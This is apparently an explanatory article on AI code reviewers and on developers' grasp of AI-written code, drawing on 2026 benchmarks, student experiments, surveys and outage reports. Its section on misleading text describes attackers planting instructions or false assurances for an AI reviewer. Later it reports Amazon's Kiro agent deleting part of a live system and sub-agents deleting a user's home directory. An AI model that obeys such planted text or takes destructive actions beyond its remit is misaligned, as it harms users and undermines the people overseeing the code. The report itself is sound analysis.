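Like people, the AI agents had more trouble with large changes. The odds of catching a bug fell by about 41% for each standard deviation increase in the size of the change. The odds were 2.6 times as high for bugs visible in the changed lines as for bugs that required other files, knowledge of the project or a run of the program to find, such as the online shop's refund error.

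The researchers also tested two large company repositories, where bugs of that kind were more common and the agents' performance dropped by up to 25.5%. Across the main models, agents opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of runs on the public projects but correctly identified the bug in only 56.2%. People were relatively better at catching maintenance problems, and the AI at catching severe bugs.

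Some faults are in the request rather than the code. In *Agents Supersede the Reviewer, Not the Review*, Crosley reports that the three AI reviewers he runs on his own changes catch real defects every day. But he argues that an agent checks code against the specification it receives and can't tell whether that specification describes the right thing to build.

Other independent tests give very different scores. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) turned human reviewers' comments into automatic tests to see whether an AI's review would lead a coding agent to fix the same problems. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used 265 changes that introduced security holes into software such as Firefox and OpenSSL. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) traced problems from SWE-bench Verified back to the pull requests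 that caused them.

| Test | What the AI had to find | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, March 2026 | Issues that human reviewers had raised | About 40% |
| CRBugBench, October 2026 | Bugs that people had confirmed and fixed | 71.9% for the best agent |
| Yang and colleagues' security test, October 2026 | Real security holes | 32.5% to 78.1% across eight models |
| Pereira and colleagues, November 2026 | Defects behind SWE-bench problems | About 33% for the best systems |

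The 33% in the last row is a poor guide to the best reviewers available in December. It comes from older models, such as GPT-5.2, which mostly reviewed the text of a change without exploring the project or running anything. On CRBugBench, the best score rose from 47.7% for models from February 2026 to 71.9% for models from July, and stronger models have come out since.

The same test shows how figures like Anthropic's 1% can mislead. The AI judges rated 78% of the comments from Google's reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, as useful, so a team that looked only at the comments would have thought the tool was doing well, but it found only 8.1% of the known defects.

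AI reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and reject correct work. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes a test of twelve current models on hardware designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but the models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. Developers who get that many false alarms will probably stop reading them.

### When two reviewers miss the same bugs

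A team can add a second reviewer to catch what the first one misses. Suppose each misses 20% of bugs. If their errors are independent, the second misses 20% of the bugs that got past the first, so 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% get past both. If they miss exactly the same bugs, the second adds nothing and 20% get through. In general, the share that both miss is

0.04 + 0.16 × *ρ*

where *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. At a correlation of 0.5, 12% of bugs get past both, three times as many as with independent errors.

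People and AI miss some of the same bugs. In CRBugBench, people missed 50% of the bugs and Claude Opus 5 missed 28.1%. If their errors were independent, both would have missed about 14% of the bugs. Both actually missed 17.9%, a correlation of about 0.17. The overlap becomes much larger if people stop reading the code themselves. Developers have told The Pragmatic Engineer that some of their colleagues simply approve a change when the AI has no real comments. Those colleagues miss everything the AI misses, so their review catches no additional bugs.

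Critics of AI review worry most about an AI checking code from a similar model. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that two models from one family learned from much the same data and so have the same blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) offers some support, finding that models from the same developer made more similar errors, as did more accurate models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. With four options per question, random errors would match a third of the time. But the study used mostly multiple-choice questions, and reviewing code is a different task.

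Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared pairs of AI reviews on 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, ten of them code, with 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from mixing models. A cheaper model from Google was no better than Claude at checking Claude's work.

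In CRBugBench, by contrast, combining reviews by different models worked no better than combining several reviews by one model. A single review by GPT-5.6 Sol caught about 57% of the bugs. Three reviews by that model together caught about 61%, and reviews by three different models together caught about 60%. Two of those three models came from OpenAI, so the mixture was not very varied.

In a more striking example from Osmani, an engineer ran four commercial AI reviewers on 146 pull requests. Of the places they flagged, 93.4% were each flagged by only one of the four. This is a good argument for trying more than one tool, but false alarms would also differ from tool to tool, and Osmani doesn't say how many of the flagged places contained real bugs.

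None of these experiments measures how often a model overlooks the kind of mistake it makes itself. Song planted the errors, and many of the changes in CRBugBench date from before coding agents existed. Using a reviewer from another developer is a cheap precaution, but a company that multiplies the two miss rates will probably overestimate its safety.

### Text that misleads the reviewer

Different models can also make the same mistake because they read the same misleading text. In one CRBugBench task, from the browser-testing tool Selenium, a code comment and the change description both stated what a condition was supposed to do. The code did something else, but every model accepted it.

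Nobody had set out to deceive the models in that case, but an attacker could, by hiding instructions or false assurances in text that an AI reviewer will read. A second model might believe them too. A reviewer that runs the program can test these assurances instead of trusting them, but running code accounted for only 8% of the agents' steps in CRBugBench. Anthropic's reviewer can't approve a change by itself, which limits what an attacker gains by fooling it. That protection works only if the person who approves the change does more than check whether the AI objected.

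## What happens when developers do not understand their code

A person who approves a change after an AI has reviewed it adds little unless they know something about the program that the AI missed. Several experiments in 2026 tested how well people understand code they produced with AI. The experiments were small and relied heavily on students, but they measured understanding directly.

### Students who built a game with an agent

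*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of coding agents. The researchers gave 54 computer science students up to 50 minutes to build a website for a game like noughts and crosses, with a five-by-five board and two moves per turn. Some students, chosen at random, had an agent that edited their files. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools used GPT-4.1.

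The students then answered 12 questions about their own code, seeing only the snippets in the questions.

| What the question asked | Correct with the agent | Correct with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this code changed? | 74% | 75% |

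Overall, the agent group scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower, which is a large effect. Guessing would give 50% on the second question, so students who had used the agent could hardly recognise their own code. But that question tests memory, and a person can understand a program without remembering how each line looked. The last question is a better test of comprehension because students had to predict the code's behaviour, and the groups did equally well on it.

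Balepur and colleagues suggest that the last question may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent still learn how the website behaves. The first explanation seems doubtful because both groups got a quarter of the answers wrong. But each student answered only about three such questions, so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

Students who had scored higher on an earlier web programming quiz wrote more accurate games with the chatbot than lower scorers did. With the agent, the two groups' games were equally accurate, but the lower scorers still understood theirs less. A teacher or employer who saw only the games made with the agent couldn't have told which students understood them.

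Next, everyone had 20 minutes to add a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button. This time all of them had only the chatbot, and the two groups did about equally well. A statistical model splits the agent group's lead, in percentage points, into three parts:

17.7 − 20.4 + 6.5 = 3.8

The agent group gained 17.7 points from starting with a more accurate game and lost 20.4 from understanding it less. The remaining 6.5 points could easily be due to chance, and so could the overall difference between the groups, whose 95% confidence interval runs from −16 to +24. The study therefore did not find a difference, but it doesn't rule one out.

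Part of the 17.7 points comes from the scoring, because students lost marks for the new way to win if their first game couldn't detect any win. The 20.4 points are a causal effect estimated from a correlation, since nobody can randomly assign students to understand their code. A developer at work would normally ask the agent for a reset button, so the result matters most when the agent is unavailable or has failed.

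How the students used the agent may also matter. Seven who at some point accepted its changes file by file scored 78% on average, and six who let changes through automatically scored 62%, but the first group also knew more beforehand. Six students who asked the agent to explain the project averaged 64%, the lowest of any prompting style. Students who were already lost may have been the most likely to ask, so this result is little evidence for or against Sanfilippo's practice of questioning an agent about its design.

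### One's own code, an AI's and a stranger's

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested how well 35 people, including students, academics and professional developers, could find errors in code. Each participant wrote one short Java method by hand and another with an AI chatbot, and read only the description of a third. The researchers then planted errors in all three methods, such as a minus sign in place of a plus, for the participants to find.

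People found 11% more errors in the code they had written themselves than in the code they had produced with the chatbot, and finished 20% faster. An AI-written article, Pipeline Mag's *The AI Comprehension Gap Tracks Presence, Not Authorship* (2026), gives detailed figures that fit these totals:

| Code | Errors found | Time per error |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds |
| Produced with the chatbot | 80% | 41.6 seconds |
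| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds |

The chatbot cut programming time from 24.7 minutes to 14.5. Saving ten minutes seems worth nine extra seconds per error, even allowing for the errors people missed. But these people wrote prompts and fitted the answers into a single method. Pipeline Mag argues that a developer who lets an agent work alone is closer to someone reading a stranger's code. That is plausible, and the students who couldn't recognise their own game code are some evidence for it.

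Participants who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task understood significantly less. One participant described this approach as "tests pass, zap, done".

### Learning a skill and losing one

Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied how people learn, rather than how well they know a particular program. In their trial for Anthropic, 52 mostly junior engineers worked with an unfamiliar Python library, some with AI and some without. Pipeline Mag reports that the AI group scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others, and was not significantly faster. The gap was widest on debugging questions, according to Scientific American. Anthropic sells a coding agent, so it had no commercial reason to want this result.

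The trial suggests that developers who hand over the work while learning a new tool will be worse at checking that kind of work later. It doesn't show that professionals lose anything by using AI with a library they know well, and one session can't show whether the AI group would have caught up after a month. *AI-coding tools could be breaking the junior engineer pipeline* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a similar result from a University of New South Wales study, in which students scored higher with AI but retained less.

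There is much less evidence on whether experienced people lose skills they already have. The worry is greatest for engineers who deal with failures in running systems. InfoQ (2026) describes a "Leftover Principle", under which automation handles the routine problems and leaves people with the strange ones. An engineer who used to deal with 50 failures a year, five of them hard, would see only the five hard ones and get far less practice. Great Circle (2026) adds that an engineer who worked on a service last week may notice something odd that someone who hadn't worked on it recently would miss.

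Neither offers data. Czerwonka and colleagues did find that reviewers made more useful comments as they got to know part of a program, which suggests that recent practice matters. But if AI resolves the 45 routine failures faster, customers may be better off even if the other five take longer. A company could also have engineers rehearse failures, as airline pilots do in simulators.

### From short exercises to large systems

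Other experiments had more mixed results. Oertel and colleagues cite one with 21 people that found no major difference in comprehension with or without AI, although people who let the AI lead struggled when they had to work without it. In another, with 15 people, GitHub's assistant Copilot improved people's performance on an existing program but not their understanding of it. People who checked their work often understood more.

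Experienced developers also differ from one another. Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, watched ten of them use an agent on a program they didn't know. For eight, test results matched how well they could explain the solution. Of the other two, one passed most of the tests but couldn't explain the solution, and one explained it well but passed few tests. Ten people are too few to show how common either case is.

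Professionals might understand more of an agent's code than the students did, because they expect to maintain it. Only 16% of the students expected to have to extend their game. Oertel and colleagues describe psychology experiments in which people who handed part of a task to a tool remembered less of it. The effect almost disappeared when people knew their memory would be tested.

There are also reasons to expect a larger loss on big systems. When the students used the agent, their main file was about 125 lines long, and they answered questions about it straight away. A professional may return after six months to thousands of lines that agents have since changed. None of these experiments tested whether a team knows how the parts of a large program fit together, the knowledge that mattered most to Naur.

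### Comprehension debt at work

Osmani's *Comprehension Debt* (2026) defines the term as the growing gap between how much code a system contains and how much of it anybody really understands. By that definition, every unread line adds to the debt, even in a program nobody will ever need to change. Oertel and colleagues take a more useful definition from earlier work, in which the debt is the gap between what a team understands and what it needs to understand for its current or future work. A team can't measure this gap precisely, because it doesn't know what it will have to change next year.

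Developers sometimes take on this debt deliberately. In interviews for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, published in July 2026, developers described accepting code because it worked and they were under pressure to move on. One knew there was "a landmine in the AI-generated code" but carried on. Another said a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, and that people had started to give up reading them.

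The developers said that agents also made the code harder to read by adding conditions to functions that were already long, instead of reorganising them, and by leaving old versions in place next to new ones. Anyone who later wanted to change such a program would first have to work out which version was in use.

The interviewers then asked 80 other people who build agents about possible remedies. Only 54% rated handing maintenance back to AI as effective, one of the lowest ratings for any practice in the study. More people, 67%, gave that rating to a more radical idea, which is to keep the specification and tests and have an agent rebuild the program when it needs to change. The code in any particular version would then matter less, but users could lose any behaviour that nobody had written down.

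The interviewees build coding agents for a living, so their complaints are more believable than a rival's would be. They also use these tools more than most developers do, and may have met these problems earlier. Of the 20 interviewed, 16 said they now finish code faster and none said they had slowed down, so the debt had not yet cancelled out the gain for them.

*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports on a survey of 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies with complex, critical software. They estimated that 35% of AI-generated code reaches production before their teams fully understand it. The research firm Coleman Parkes ran the survey for Undo, which sells debugging tools and gains if companies worry about bugs they can't explain. The 35% is best read as a sign of concern, because the leaders were estimating what other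 people understand, and few teams fully understood all their code before AI.

The same leaders said their engineers spend 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 hours producing code. That doesn't show that debugging has increased, because if AI cuts the time spent writing code, debugging will make up a larger share of the combined time even if it takes as long as before.

### Outages and their causes

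In the Undo survey, 81% of leaders said their organisation had suffered an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. That sounds alarming, but it would be unsurprising even if AI's code were exactly as reliable as people's. Suppose a company has three incidents in six months, each caused by one change, and AI wrote half of all changes. The chance that AI wrote at least one of the three is

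1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%

The survey has no figure from before AI, so it can't show whether incidents have become more common. InfoQ's headline, *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026), therefore goes further than the evidence.

Individual outages could reveal more, but companies rarely publish enough detail. The best-known reports concern Amazon. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, change a live system in December 2025, and that Kiro had deleted and recreated part of the system. The disruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon said it affected only the service that shows customers their cloud costs, and only in one region. The company blamed overly broad access permissions rather than AI, and began requiring a colleague's review before anyone could get access to live systems.

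In March the newspaper reported on a series of outages at Amazon's online shop and an internal note that listed AI-assisted changes as one factor. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code.

The two sides agree that an AI tool played some part in the December disruption but disagree about how much of the disruption to blame on it. Neither side says that engineers had released code they didn't understand. An agent with permission to delete a live system is dangerous even if its users can explain every line of the program. Tighter permissions and a second person's approval are sensible responses to that danger, but they do little about comprehension debt.

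Some incidents in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* also involved what agents did rather than the code they wrote. In one, thousands of sub-agents lost track of their instructions and deleted a user's home directory.

A lack of understanding could still have made some outages worse, because a team that doesn't know a program will probably take longer to repair it. To find out, companies would have to record after each failure how long the repair took and whether anyone could have explained the faulty code before it failed. The public accounts of these outages don't include that information.

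### Whether agents can do the understanding

Comprehension debt would matter much less if an agent could always explain and repair the code. But in *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents*, Balepur and colleagues found that agents were worse at merging similar pieces of code than at simpler tasks. The 6,840 simpler tasks included deleting unused functions and passing a new value down through a chain of functions. The six agents were GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7. Models without tools got worse even at the simpler tasks as the tasks grew larger.

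The researchers designed the merging task to require a lot of understanding but little editing. Each piece of code was five to 200 lines long. An online shop might need such a merge to combine the pricing rules for its website with those for its phone orders. To disguise the similarities between the pieces, the researchers renamed variables, reordered and split lines, and rewrote expressions, for example turning 3*a* into *a* + *a* + *a*.

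Claude Opus 4.7 solved the task when the code was 50 lines long and had trouble only with longer code. Many of the models without tools never got half of the tasks right. But the agents' programs still behaved correctly in more than 90% of cases. Most failures occurred because the agent didn't recognise that code in two places was the same, so it left both copies. This makes maintenance harder, since somebody may later correct one copy and miss the other, but it is less serious than breaking the program.

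Evidence from real projects is weaker. On SWE-bench Verified, agents that took more steps to read and analyse code succeeded less often (correlation −0.20), as did agents that edited more lines (−0.16). Neither measure explains more than about 4% of the variation in success, and agents probably read more because a task is hard.

Better models would very likely fix much of this. Opus already handled sizes at which weaker agents failed. Better models may also make human skill matter less. If an agent misdescribes the code in ten of every 100 changes and the developer notices six of the mistakes, four get through. If a better agent makes only one mistake per 100 changes, an average of 0.9 gets through, even if the developer is out of practice and notices only one mistake in ten.

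But if the team also merges eight times as many changes, it lets through about seven mistakes in the time it used to let through four. Whether people can safely stop understanding their code therefore depends on whether agents become reliable faster than teams increase their output, and no study has measured both together.

Running the program or using a second agent can catch some wrong explanations without any human skill, but other mistakes happen because the necessary facts aren't in the code. A developer interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* said he sometimes has to ask a colleague why code was written a certain way, which the model can't do. Teams can tell an agent to stop and ask instead of guessing, and 84% of those surveyed rated this as effective, but it works only while someone still knows the answer.

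It also requires the agent to realise that something is missing. An agent that reads the shop's refund code can correctly report that the code refunds an item's list price. To see that this is a mistake, someone has to remember that the shop now gives discounts and realise that the customer may have paid less. A good agent might well make that connection. If it doesn't, the manager could catch the error without knowing Python, but she would need to know more about the program than that its tests pass.
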